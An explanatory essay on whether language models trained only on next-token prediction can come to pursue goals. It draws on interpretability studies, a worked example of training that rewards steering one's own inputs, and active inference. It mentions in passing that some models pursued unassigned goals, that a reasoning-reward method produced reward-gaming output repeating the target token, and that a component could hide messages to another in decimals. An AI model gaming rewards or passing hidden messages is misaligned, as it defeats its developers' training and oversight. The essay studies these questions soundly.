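# Can a System Trained Only to Predict Come to Pursue Goals?

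## What prediction training is, and what counts as a goal

A language model is a computer program that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that might come next. Developers train it by running it on an enormous collection of documents and repeatedly adjusting it to give more probability to what the documents actually contain. This procedure doesn't specify a goal for the model to pursue. The model is scored on its guesses about text that people have already written, and its guesses can't change that text. Yet models first trained this way now write and run software and make and carry out plans, and some have pursued goals that nobody gave them. Researchers disagree about whether those goals come from the prediction training, the training that follows it, or the way people use the model, partly because they disagree about what a goal is.

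### From guessing text to acting

The pieces of text are tokens: words, or parts of words, that the model handles as units. The phrase "statistical relationship" might break into "stat", "istical" and "relationship", to take an example from the philosopher Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* In pretraining, the first phase of training, the model receives the beginning of a passage and outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The training program then looks up the token that really came next and computes a penalty, the loss:

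loss = −log(probability the model gave to the true next token)

Suppose the passage begins "The capital of Poland is" and the next token is "Warsaw". With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if the model gave "Warsaw" a probability of 0.5, 0.11 if it gave 0.9, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. The program averages the loss over many tokens, and a procedure called gradient descent slightly adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its predictions, often billions of them) in the direction that lowers the average.

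The logarithm heavily penalizes overconfidence. Suppose 80% of passages with this opening continue with "Warsaw" and the other 20% with "Kraków". A model that gives the two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an average loss of 0.50, while a model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has an average loss of 0.93, because its loss on each "Kraków" is so high. A model gets the lowest average loss when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text, whether or not the text is true.

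A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. Given a question, a base model may continue with an answer or with more questions, because questions follow one another in exam papers.

Everything after pretraining is called post-training. Fine-tuning on example answers usually keeps the same loss but changes the documents. Developers collect conversations in which an assistant replies well, and the model learns to predict the replies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole answer or takes a series of actions, a grader scores the result, and training raises the probability of the choices that led to high scores. Williams describes a version called reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a second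 network learns to predict their preferences, then acts as the grader. Pretraining, by contrast, is consequence-blind, meaning that it gives the model no credit for anything its output brings about.

### How to tell whether something has a goal

A goal is an outcome that a system chooses its actions to bring about, and that it keeps working towards when circumstances change. This working definition doesn't require feelings or consciousness, so a machine could meet it, but it doesn't specify how to test whether a system has a goal.

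One check for a goal is to block a system's usual route and see whether it reaches the same end another way, as a commuter does by taking the bus when the train fails to arrive. But a ball in a bowl also returns to the bottom from wherever you push it. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), a study of an artificial-life simulation, discusses this case in connection with a proposal by Heylighen, who treats goal-directedness as a tendency to return to the same state after disturbances. Heylighen excludes the ball by restricting the term to systems far from equilibrium, which are roughly those kept going by a flow of energy. The restriction looks ad hoc, and *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* objects that it could exclude systems with very rich behaviour merely because they handle energy in an unusual way.

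The philosopher Bennett (1993) offers a better remedy in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. He holds that we can legitimately explain behaviour by wants and beliefs only when they unite episodes that no simpler explanation unites. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it meets a certain chemical. One stimulus and one movement cover everything it does, so a desire for food adds nothing to the explanation. But if an animal digs in one place, gives chase in another and lies in wait in a third, its movements have little in common except that each tends to get it food, so the goal helps explain them. The ball is like the sea creature, because gravity and the shape of the bowl explain all its movements.

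Researchers can also intervene inside the system. If it contains a representation of the outcome, and that representation guides its behaviour, then altering the representation should redirect the behaviour. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a small network (not a language model) that had learned by reinforcement learning to find cheese in mazes. About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels, out of 128, whose activity tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced that activity with activity from another maze. This changed the network's preferred move at a key junction in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the computation was often enough to send the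 network towards a spot the researchers chose. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network probably also tracks the cheese in ways they did not find.

The last check uses only the system's behavior. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Dennett (1971) considers how a player might predict a chess computer's moves. You could trace the electricity through the circuits (the physical stance) or follow the program's instructions step by step (the design stance). Both are hopeless in practice with a good chess computer, but you can predict its moves by assuming that it will make the best one, given the goal of winning and the information it has. This is the intentional stance. Dennett (1981) concedes in *True Believers* that a lectern also behaves exactly like something that wants to stay where it is. But we already knew that it would stay put, so the supposed desire predicts nothing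 new. Dennett holds that we can freely choose whether to adopt the stance, but that whether it succeeds is an objective fact.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) dispute that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. Their main target is a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, which says that a decision is directed at a goal to the extent that assuming the system is optimising for that goal predicts the decision well. They point out that in a maze with no cheese, random wandering is as good a way for a mouse to get cheese as any other. When there is cheese and the mouse runs to it, the hypotheses that it wants this cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger all predict the same run. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits the system it describes.

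The objection succeeds against the view that a stretch of behaviour picks out exactly one goal, but it shows less than the title suggests. Further trials, such as offering the mouse bread, can distinguish between some of the rival descriptions, and how well a description fits is still a fact about the mouse. We can therefore treat having a goal as a matter of degree, always judged by comparing one description with others. That is enough for asking whether a given kind of training makes a goal description fit a model better than it did before.

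### A language model in a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined both the behaviour and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model whose weights OpenAI has published. The model was given a grid drawn in text characters, showing walls, its own position and a goal square, and chose to move one step up, down, left or right at each turn. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and from open floor to mazes. The researchers computed the best moves from every position and compared the model's choices with them.

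The model made more mistakes on larger and more cluttered grids, but this could reflect a lack of skill as easily as a lack of purpose. It was more informative that the model's performance did not change significantly when the researchers reflected, rotated or transposed a grid, or swapped start and goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every trial, though the prompt had explained how keys and doors work, so the model did not come up with the detour on its own. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. The researchers conjecture that the model associates keys with progress because of the games described in its training text, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt.

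To study the model's internal activity, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that try to read information from it. Using the activity just before the model began to reason, a probe could label about 70% of the squares correctly, and its estimates of the model's own position and the goal's position were on average less than two squares off. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the imprecise map decoded from the model. Some would match by luck, since there were only four moves to choose from, and the real grid still accounted for the model's moves overall slightly better than the decoded map (about 87% against 82.5%). Still, the result suggests that a fair share of the failures came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Using the activity after the model had reasoned, probes also recovered the next move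 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and found traces of plans several steps long.

Altering the model's activity was much less successful than reading it. The researchers took activity from a run with the goal or the agent in another place and patched it into a single layer. In 456 attempts, this never changed the chosen move. Patching every layer at once always changed it, but replacing all the activity over the text of the grid is close to showing the model a different grid, so this result is little help in locating where a goal might be represented. The case for GPT-OSS-20B therefore rests mainly on behaviour and on what the probes could read, and the internal evidence is weaker than it is for the maze network.

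*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, measures the gap between having information and using it. The researchers estimated how much value the model loses by making its actual move instead of the best move given the state that probes read from its activity. The loss fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 after it, even though the decoded picture of the grid became vaguer. These figures are rough, because the researchers inferred the values from the model's own choices, and the inferred values predicted only 45% of new moves after reasoning. Their plainest evidence that a system can contain facts relevant to a goal without acting on them is three cases in which the model, when asked, correctly reported that a wall blocked the direction it had chosen.

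Neither study can show where the steering came from, because OpenAI had put GPT-OSS-20B through both pretraining and post-training, including reinforcement learning, before the grid experiments.

### Training process, model and character

If a language model's output shows a goal, the goal might belong to the training process, to the trained model, or to a character, meaning a speaker or agent whose words and actions the model is writing. In familiar cases, one of these has a goal that another lacks.

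A thermostat closes a switch when the temperature drops. Its makers chose that design because they want warm rooms. Dennett notes that the same mechanism, with other parts attached, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so hardly anything in it is about warmth. The thermostat fails Bennett's standard outright. The goal belongs almost wholly to its makers.

A chess program, by contrast, picks moves for their effects on the board, and if you close off one attack, it finds another. Winning is the program's goal, even though programmers gave it that goal and may themselves care only about sales. Some theorists would disagree. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on the theory of agency, contrasts a target that a designer assigns to a machine with the way an organism offsets disturbances and so keeps itself in existence. But requiring a system to maintain itself is a stronger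 demand than requiring it to steer toward an outcome, and a chess program steers without maintaining itself. A system also doesn't always end up with the goal its makers intended. Mini and colleagues studied a maze-solving network that had been trained with cheese always near the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes ran past it to the corner.

A fictional character can have goals that the novelist does not share. The murderer in a detective story wants the inheritance, and if the door is locked he will come in by the window. Readers often correctly predict the next chapter by asking what he wants. The novelist wants to write a good book and does not want anyone killed. A language model that continues the story will also write a scheming murderer, and the scheming alone is not evidence that the model has the murderer's goal. The comparison is imperfect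 because a novelist certainly has goals of her own, while a base model may have none.

A base model can be judged by how well it predicts without having good prediction as a goal in the sense of steering. Gradient descent moves the weights towards low loss, but the resulting model need not choose any token in order to lower it. Williams defends something close to the view that a base model does have this goal, arguing that a system's task is whatever its training selected for. Suppose that Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people heard. A purely pretrained model that still continued with "Warsaw" would be succeeding at its task of predicting the probable next token, while a model also trained with human feedback would be failing if it did the same, because its task includes giving true answers. This seems a sensible way to decide what counts as an error.

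Prediction could still lead to goals in several ways. A system that can act may make its own predictions come true, and a fixed prediction about what it will sense (a preference prior, in the theory called active inference) then works much like a goal. A model without goals may produce characters that have them, and those characters can affect the world once someone connects the model to tools. When a model's outputs become its inputs, or enter the text that later models learn from, its predictions start to shape what it or those later models must predict. A forecast that people read can change the event it is about, and scoring such forecasts may favour the ones that make themselves come true. Planning may be the best way to predict text that planners wrote, in which case training could build a planner inside the predictor. Post-training may either bring out a character that the model could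 already produce after pretraining or create a new agent.

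## What next-token training rewards and what it does not

Pretraining on fixed text rewards a model for computing information early in a passage if that information helps it predict later parts. It does not reward the model for choosing tokens that would make those later parts easier to predict, because the document supplies every token.

### Three kinds of short-sightedness

AI researchers call a system myopic if it disregards the future in some way. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes three meanings of the term.

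A system is cognitively myopic if it doesn't consider the future at all. Pretraining discourages this, because the next word of a text often depends on what the writer means to say after it. For example, working out how the opponent could reply helps to predict a strong player's next move in a recorded chess game. One of the researchers who examined Anthropic's model Claude gives a smaller example in a comment on the LessWrong post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. When asked what you call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer". "An" is likely only because "astronomer" is likely to follow it, so a model that had not predicted the noun could only guess from how common "a" and "an" are.

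A system is value-myopic if it gives weight only to the accuracy of its next prediction. Pretraining need not produce such a system. Each loss concerns a single token, but the training program adds up the losses over a whole passage, and a computation early in the passage can affect many of them. Training can therefore favour a model that predicts one token slightly worse and several later tokens better.

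The third property is consequence-blindness, which the post also attributes to pretraining on human text, because that text is fixed and the model's predictions don't change it. If a recorded chess game lasted sixty moves, giving high probability to an early checkmate doesn't shorten it. Training rewards accuracy over the whole passage, but it doesn't reward making the passage easy to predict. The post lists confusing the two among the most common mistakes about the subject.

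These claims are about training, and a trained model may not match them. For instance, it may come to contain a search process with its own objective. The premise that the text is fixed also weakens when developers train on text that earlier models wrote.

### How later errors shape earlier computation

Most language models are transformers. A transformer runs the same stack of layers at every position in a passage, and a mechanism called attention lets each position use the model's internal activity from earlier ones. In the passage "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", the model predicts "Paris" at the word "in" and can use what it computed at "Tower". If the prediction is poor, gradient descent adjusts the model's weights to improve its computation at both "Tower" and "in".

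Write L_j for the loss at position j of a passage with n positions, and θ_i for the weights as the model uses them at position i. (They are the same weights everywhere, but it helps to track their uses separately.) The training signal for the work done at position i is then

∂L_i/∂θ_i + ∂L_(i+1)/∂θ_i + … + ∂L_n/∂θ_i

The term ∂L_i/∂θ_i rewards predicting the next token. The other terms reward work that helps with later tokens, which is why training is not value-myopic. They conflict with ∂L_i/∂θ_i only when the network lacks the capacity to do both. Several commenters on the 2023 post agree that a network with unlimited capacity could prepare for later tokens without getting worse at predicting the next one.

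None of these terms depends on a token that the model chose. After the model outputs its probabilities for a position, the training program scores them and then gives the model the document's real token, even if the model gave that token a very low probability. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) suggest in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that this practice, called teacher forcing, may weaken the pressure to plan as well as removing the pressure to steer. A model that fails to foresee "accountant", and so predicts "a" where the text has "an", is penalized once for the mistake and then given "an". When the model writes its own text, the wrong article stays in the sentence.

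### A two-step example

In a comment on *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, Caspar Oesterheld describes a small system that makes the difference precise. The system computes an internal summary, f, of an input x. One component, g1, uses f to predict a value z1. Another, g2, uses f and the true z1 to predict a second value, z2. Errors on z1 train f and g1, and errors on z2 train f and g2.

Suppose that z1 is 0 or 1 equally often, that z2 is always 0 when z1 is 0, and that z2 is a coin toss when z1 is 1. An accurate system gives z1 = 0 a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69. Its loss on z2 is 0 when z1 is 0 and 0.69 when z1 is 1, or 0.35 on average. Although z2 is easier to predict when z1 is 0, the system can't reduce its loss by giving z1 = 0 a higher probability. If it raises that probability to 90%, its loss on z1 rises to 1.20 and its loss on z2 stays at 0.35, because z1 in the data is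 still 1 half the time.

Now the system draws z1 from its own probabilities, and the world produces z2 based on that draw. If the system gives 90% probability to the z1 that makes z2 certain, z2 is a coin toss only one time in ten, and the average loss on z2 falls to 0.07. The loss on z1 still compares the system's probabilities with the original data.

| Probability given to z1 = 0 | Loss on z1 | Loss on z2, true z1 | Total | Loss on z2, system's own z1 | Total |
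|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.35 | 1.04 | 0.35 | 1.04 |
| 66% | 0.75 | 0.35 | 1.09 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 1.20 | 0.35 | 1.55 | 0.07 | 1.27 |

A tilt of 90% improves the score on z2 but not the total score, because it loses too much accuracy on z1. A milder tilt does improve the total, and the best tilt is about 66%. With the true z1, any tilt makes the total worse.

Training rewards steering only if the system's output is fed back in and what follows depends on that output. If the program fed in the system's own z1 but scored its z2 prediction against the z2 in the original data, the loss on z2 would be 0.56 whatever the system had predicted for z1. The training signal must also reach a component that can steer. Oesterheld points out that training would not push g1 to steer even when g1 is fed its own output, because only errors on z1 train it. Training would instead push f,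 which could lead g1 to produce outputs that help g2. In a language model, the same weights do the work of f, g1 and g2.

Oesterheld also considers whether a system might leave itself messages. Suppose z1 is the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and z2 is the eleventh, 89. If g2 is too small to compute 89 from scratch but can add, g1 could help by answering 55.0000000000034, with the ninth number, 34, in the decimals. Training would remove this behavior, because the decimals make the answer slightly wrong and g2 receives the plain 55 whatever g1 answers. But f could still pass 34 along in the summary.

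Direct tests for steering are harder to design than they look. In late 2022, Murphy and Megan asked GPT-3 models to choose at random between options A and B, one toxic and the other friendly. Across 1,088 prompts, the base models showed almost no preference, while three of four fine-tuned models tended to avoid the toxic option. Those three seemed to be avoiding the toxic text that would follow the letter, but Murphy and Megan later realised that a model with no foresight could do the same if it had learned to avoid tokens that appear next to toxic words in the prompt. The base models' lack of preference is also only weak evidence against steering, because pretraining does not reward them for avoiding toxic text.

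They suggest a better test for base models. Suppose that "this" occurs 10,000 times in the training text, followed 9,999 times by ordinary English and once by a strange symbol and an endless run of the letter a. The run is very easy to predict, so a model that steered towards predictable text would produce the symbol after "this" far more often than once in 10,000 times. They would be surprised if GPT-3 did so.

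### How much models prepare for later tokens

Training can reward early preparation without much of it happening. The 2023 post cites an interpretability study called ROME, which found that a model starts retrieving facts about the Eiffel Tower as soon as the name appears, even though the next word is probably "is". But those facts may also help predict the next word, which could have been "in" or "was". In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) call this explanation "breadcrumbs", meaning that the model computes what helps with the current prediction and the result happens to be useful at later positions. The alternative is "pre-caching", in which the model computes something now because it will help later.

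To tell them apart, they trained models without the part of the gradient that adjusts the computation at one position to reduce errors at later ones. A model trained this way can still read its earlier activations. If it predicts as well as an ordinary model, breadcrumbs are enough, meaning that the features computed to predict the current token also suffice for predicting later ones.

The first experiment used an artificial task that should require pre-caching. At each position, a small two-layer transformer received a random number x and a switch. With the switch off, the right answer was x. With it on, the answer was the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers, which is too much for such a small model to compute at once. The model can solve the task by computing each sine when its number arrives, even though that sine doesn't help with the current answer. Ordinary training taught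 the models to do this even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, so that about 90% of the sines were never needed. The error in that case was 0.096, compared with 1.10 when training ignored how each computation affected later predictions. Always answering zero would have given an error of 1.26.

The effect was much smaller in ordinary text. A GPT-2 model with 124 million weights reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with the later terms cut, so the restricted model gave the true token about 11% less probability on a typical prediction. A model that could not read its earlier activity at all had a loss of 5.33, so the restricted model kept most of the benefit of context. To measure how much preparing for later tokens worsens the current prediction, Wu and colleagues trained a model to predict only the next token while a separate, normally trained model supplied all the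 earlier activity. The next-token-only model had a loss of 3.26, so preparation raised the ordinary model's loss by only about 0.02 per token.

Preparation seems to matter more in larger models. The 2023 post describes informal experiments with four ordinary and four restricted transformers, ranging from 117 million to 1.5 billion weights. It reports that the restriction barely hurt performance at the smallest size and hurt it more as the models grew, but it gives no figures. Wu and colleagues found the same trend in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion weights. But they started from normally pretrained models instead of training from scratch, so some of the gap may reflect the difficulty of unlearning pre-caching in a fairly short run.

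### Planning a rhyme

The best-known evidence of a language model planning ahead comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Using a tool that breaks a model's activity into interpretable components, called features, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model instead wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".

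This resembles testing for a goal by blocking one route and seeing whether the system finds another, since the model still reached a rhyme through a different sentence. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) summarises the limits of the result. In a sample of 25 poems, injecting the feature for another word made the line end with that word 70% of the time, but the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Anthropic had also post-trained the model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the experiment can't show that prediction alone taught it to plan.

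Later studies used open models, including base models. In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues tested 23 of them, with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. They computed the average difference in a model's activity between the ends of lines with one rhyme and the ends of lines with another, then added that difference at a single token. When steered from "-ing" to "-ight", one model changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To check that the words in the middle already led toward the rhyme, they deleted the opening line and the final word and had the model fill in the ending again. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance. Base models also planned, though instruction-tuned models generally scored higher.

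Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard, under which a model plans only if its representation of a future word causes it both to write that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. Some Qwen3 models met this standard on short sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right article depends on "accountant". The version with 14 billion weights usually chose "an" when it should, and suppressing its features for the coming noun made it do so less often. The two smallest versions always chose "a". Base models did slightly better than tuned ones on this task, so pretraining alone can produce this much planning. The tuned models were much better at choosing "is" or "are" to agree with the answer to a sum, perhaps because their further training included a lot of mathematics.

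On couplets, Hanna and Ameisen could change the rhyme but found little sign that the middle of the second line had adapted to it. This conflicts with the findings of Maar and colleagues, who also tested Qwen3 models, perhaps because the tests differed. Hanna and Ameisen left the opening line in place and kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while they tested whether the new middle favoured it. The steering may have been strong enough to produce the rhyme regardless of the middle. Maar and colleagues deleted the opening line, which better isolates the middle's contribution, so they have the stronger case that some preparation takes place.

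It is less clear that other models plan at the same point as Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied models with up to 70 billion weights and found that the coming rhyme was easier to read from activity at the line break in larger models. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the new lines took the other rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost none did, because these models kept using the last word of the opening line. Jacopin made a similar replacement in small base models, and the rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he changed nothing.

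Large and small models alike often shape a line towards its rhyme, but few seem to settle on the ending before they start. This foresight also varies. In general text, Ma and Rui could predict a model's output eight tokens ahead no better than by guessing common tokens. We would expect all this from training on fixed text. Poets choose the middle of a line with the end in mind, so a model that anticipates the end predicts the middle better. When the model writes verse itself, the same anticipation works like a very short-range goal of reaching a rhyme, not of achieving a low loss.

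### Rewarding thoughts that improve predictions

In 2025 two research groups changed next-token training so that a model's own output could be rewarded for improving its predictions. In both versions, the model writes out some reasoning before it predicts the next piece of a document. The documents don't supply the right reasoning, so the model uses its own, and reinforcement learning makes the reasoning that led to better predictions more likely.

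Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) call their method reinforcement pre-training (RPT). The model makes eight attempts to predict the text at each chosen position, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the document and 0 if it doesn't. They started with a model that had already learned to reason in post-training and trained it on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions. Before RPT, the model was right on the hardest tokens 20.4% of the time when it predicted directly and 1.4% of the time when it reasoned first. After RPT, it was right 23.8% of the time when it reasoned first.

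A reward of 1 or 0 also changes which predictions are best. If "Warsaw" follows in 80% of cases and "Kraków" in 20%, a model that gives each answer in those proportions is right 68% of the time, while one that always answers "Warsaw" is right 80% of the time. RPT therefore favours always giving the most likely answer, while ordinary pretraining favours probabilities that match the frequencies.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, keep the probabilities. Their reward for a piece of reasoning is

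reward = log(probability of the true token with the reasoning) − log(probability without it)

If the reasoning raises the probability of the true token from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the reward is −0.69. The probability without reasoning comes from a slowly updated average of the model's recent versions. The average reward over the data equals the reduction in ordinary prediction loss, so the objective is still purely predictive. But the updates apply only to the reasoning tokens, which the model wrote.

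Training a base model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with this method on a billion tokens of general pretraining text raised its average score on a set of mathematics and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0. Ordinary pretraining on the same tokens raised it only to 30.9. A reward for prediction was thus enough to teach the model useful reasoning, without human ratings or a program to check its answers.

Training selects the reasoning tokens for their effects a moment later, so they are actions in a sense that ordinary predictions are not. They can also produce a high score in unwanted ways. Dong and colleagues report that an earlier method, which rewarded reasoning for being helpful, tended to produce reasoning that just repeated the target token.

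Still, the model can affect only its own later predictions. The document is fixed, so if it contains "Kraków", the model's reasoning cannot change that to "Warsaw". RPT and RLP reward a model for improving its own predictions, but not for making the text more predictable. To reward that, the text would have to depend on what the model writes, as z2 did when the system chose its own z1.

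## Active inference: how a prediction can work as a goal

Raising your arm changes what you feel next, whereas a language model in pretraining can't influence its next input. Active inference, a theory of perception and action developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators, holds that a prediction causes the arm to move. On this account, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm, signals from the muscles show that the arm is still down, and reflexes correct the error by raising the arm.

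### Raising an arm

The theory builds on predictive processing, an account of perception in which the brain runs a model of the world that constantly predicts the signals from the eyes, ears and skin. Prediction error, the difference between the signal and the prediction, is most of what travels up from the senses. *Predictions not commands* (Adams, Shipp and Friston, 2012) traces the idea to the nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz, who saw that an image on the retina can have more than one possible cause. A small object nearby and a large one far away can cast the same image, so the brain has to guess the cause using prior assumptions, such as that objects keep their size. If the guess predicts the wrong signals, the brain uses the error to correct it.

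Active inference adds that movement can also remove the error. According to Adams and colleagues, the brain sends the spinal cord a prediction of the signals that will arrive from sensors in the muscles and joints. There, the circuit behind the knee-jerk reflex compares the prediction with the actual signals, and the difference excites the nerve cells that contract the muscle, until prediction and signals match. In the conventional account, the brain instead works out which muscle commands would produce the sensations it wants, and sends those. *Reflections on agranular architecture* suggests calling the descending signals "intentions" instead of commands, because they leave the exact muscular forces to the reflexes.

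*The Anatomy of Inference* points out that the brain could also eliminate a prediction error in a muscle by revising its expectation to match the muscle's signal. The arm would then stay down. A prediction can move an arm only if the brain maintains it, despite the evidence against it, for long enough for the arm to move.

Adams and colleagues tested their proposal against anatomy. In the visual system, the connections thought to carry predictions down spread more widely than those thought to carry errors up, and they tend to modulate their targets rather than drive them. If the motor cortex sent commands, its descending connections should drive their targets. Instead, they resemble the visual connections thought to carry predictions. This fits the theory, but similar wiring is indirect evidence about what the signals mean. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems made up of humans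 and AIs, says on the AXRP podcast, in the episode *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, that predictive processing is now fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists but that active inference is not.

The reflex alone hardly counts as having a goal. Parr, Ramstead and Friston (2025), in *Priors and proprioceptive predictions*, describe reflexes as feedback loops whose set points are predictions, which makes them much like thermostats. A reflex moves the limb to the predicted position, but it doesn't choose between actions. Active inference needs more mathematics to explain that choice.

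### Two ways to lower free energy

Parr, Pezzulo and Friston (2022), in their textbook *Active Inference*, build the whole theory on a single imperative, to minimise free energy. The term comes from physics, but here it is a statistical quantity. It starts from surprise:

surprise = −ln P(o)

Here o is an observation and P(o) is the probability that the system's model gave it. This is the same formula as a language model's loss on a token, and it has nothing to do with feeling surprised. Computing P(o) can be very hard, because it means adding up every possible cause of the observation. The system can instead minimise variational free energy, which is never lower than the surprise:

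F = KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s|o)] − ln P(o)

Q(s) is the system's current belief about the hidden state of the world, s, and P(s|o) is the belief it would have if it applied Bayes' rule exactly. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(Q/P) weighted by Q, which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The system can compute F without computing the two terms separately, because F also equals the average of ln Q(s) − ln P(o, s) under Q.

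Suppose a system's model gives a room a 0.9 chance of being warm, and its thermometer is right nine times in ten. The thermometer reads cold. The model gave that reading a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the surprise is 1.71. If the system keeps its 0.9 belief that the room is warm, its free energy is 2.08. Updating by Bayes' rule lowers the probability of warmth to 0.5 and free energy to 1.71. Changing the belief again can't lower free energy further, because the reading itself remains surprising. But the system can turn on the heating. The model gives a warm reading a probability of 0.82, so once the thermometer reads warm and the system has updated its belief, free energy falls to 0.20.

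After enough cold readings, the system could instead learn that this room is usually cold. The readings would then stop being surprising, and it would have no reason to heat. To keep heating, it needs an expectation of warmth that resists learning. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) suggests that creatures are born with some expectations like this, such as a body temperature of around 37°C. In the paper's mathematics, the system holds these expectations with infinite confidence, so experience can never change them. Such a fixed distribution over outcomes is a preference prior. The literature usually calls it a "fixed prior", which Kulveit considers an unfortunate choice of words, since evidence normally updates a prior.

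### Choosing a plan

Variational free energy scores an observation that has already arrived. To choose between plans, a system has to score observations that it has not made yet, and active inference uses a different quantity for this, the expected free energy:

G(plan) = KL[Q(o|plan) ‖ P(o)] + average of H[P(o|s)]

The divergence is called risk. Q(o|plan) is the system's forecast of what it will observe if it follows the plan, and P(o) is now the preference prior, so risk measures how far the forecast is from what the system prefers. The other term, ambiguity, uses the entropy H, a measure of uncertainty, and is large when a plan leads to states in which observations would be unreliable. Da Costa and colleagues give the example of switching on a light in the dark, which reduces ambiguity. The system then chooses each plan with a probability proportional to exp(−G), so it is more likely to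 choose plans with lower expected free energy.

Suppose the preference prior assigns a probability of 0.9 to warm and 0.1 to cold. The probability of warm is 0.8 after heating and 0.2 after waiting. The thermometer is now perfect, so there is no ambiguity.

Risk of heating = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.04

Risk of waiting = 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) = 1.36

Probability of heating = exp(−0.04) / (exp(−0.04) + exp(−1.36)) = 0.79

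The system heats the room about 79% of the time. With a preference prior of 0.1 for warm and 0.9 for cold, the two risks swap, and the system waits 79% of the time, keeping the room cold. Its forecasts are the same in both cases. Da Costa and colleagues allow for a separate number that multiplies G and represents confidence in the choice of plan, which affects how consistently the system acts. If that number were 4 instead of 1, the system with the original preference for warm would heat more than 99% of the time.

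This is steering in the sense that matters for having a goal. Suppose the heater breaks, and the system learns that switching it on now gives warm a probability of only 0.2, while lighting a fire would give it 0.8. The fire then gets the score of 0.04, and the system lights it, although nobody gave it a preference for fires. Changing the preference prior redirects the system's behaviour, as changing the internal record of the cheese's position redirected the maze network, but far more reliably.

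But the preference prior, unlike an ordinary prediction, doesn't have to be accurate. The system can forecast that the room will probably be cold if it waits, and still "expect" warmth with a probability of 0.9. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, point out that an agent whose only model was biased towards what it wanted would struggle to foresee the results of its actions. They recommend keeping an accurate model of what will happen alongside a biased one of what the agent wants. A goal in active inference therefore has the mathematical form of a prediction and enters the same equations, but evidence doesn't correct it.

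### Curiosity, and what the preference is about

Expected free energy can also be split into expected preference and information gain:

G(plan) = −average of ln P(o) − information gain

Information gain is how much the system expects the observation to change its beliefs about the hidden state. In the warm room, both plans leave an 80/20 uncertainty that reading the perfect thermometer would remove, so each has an information gain of 0.50. Heating therefore scores 0.54 − 0.50 = 0.04 and waiting scores 1.86 − 0.50 = 1.36, the same totals as before.

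Because information gain lowers G, a system may gather information before it seeks a reward. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) simulates an agent at the junction of a T-shaped maze. One arm holds a reward, and a cue elsewhere in the maze shows which arm. If both arms are equally likely to hold the reward, the cue has an information gain of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), so going to the cue first can be worthwhile even though there is no reward there. Planning methods that only maximise expected reward can also favour gathering information if they work out how the agent would use it later, but in active inference, information gain lowers G even if the agent never uses the information.

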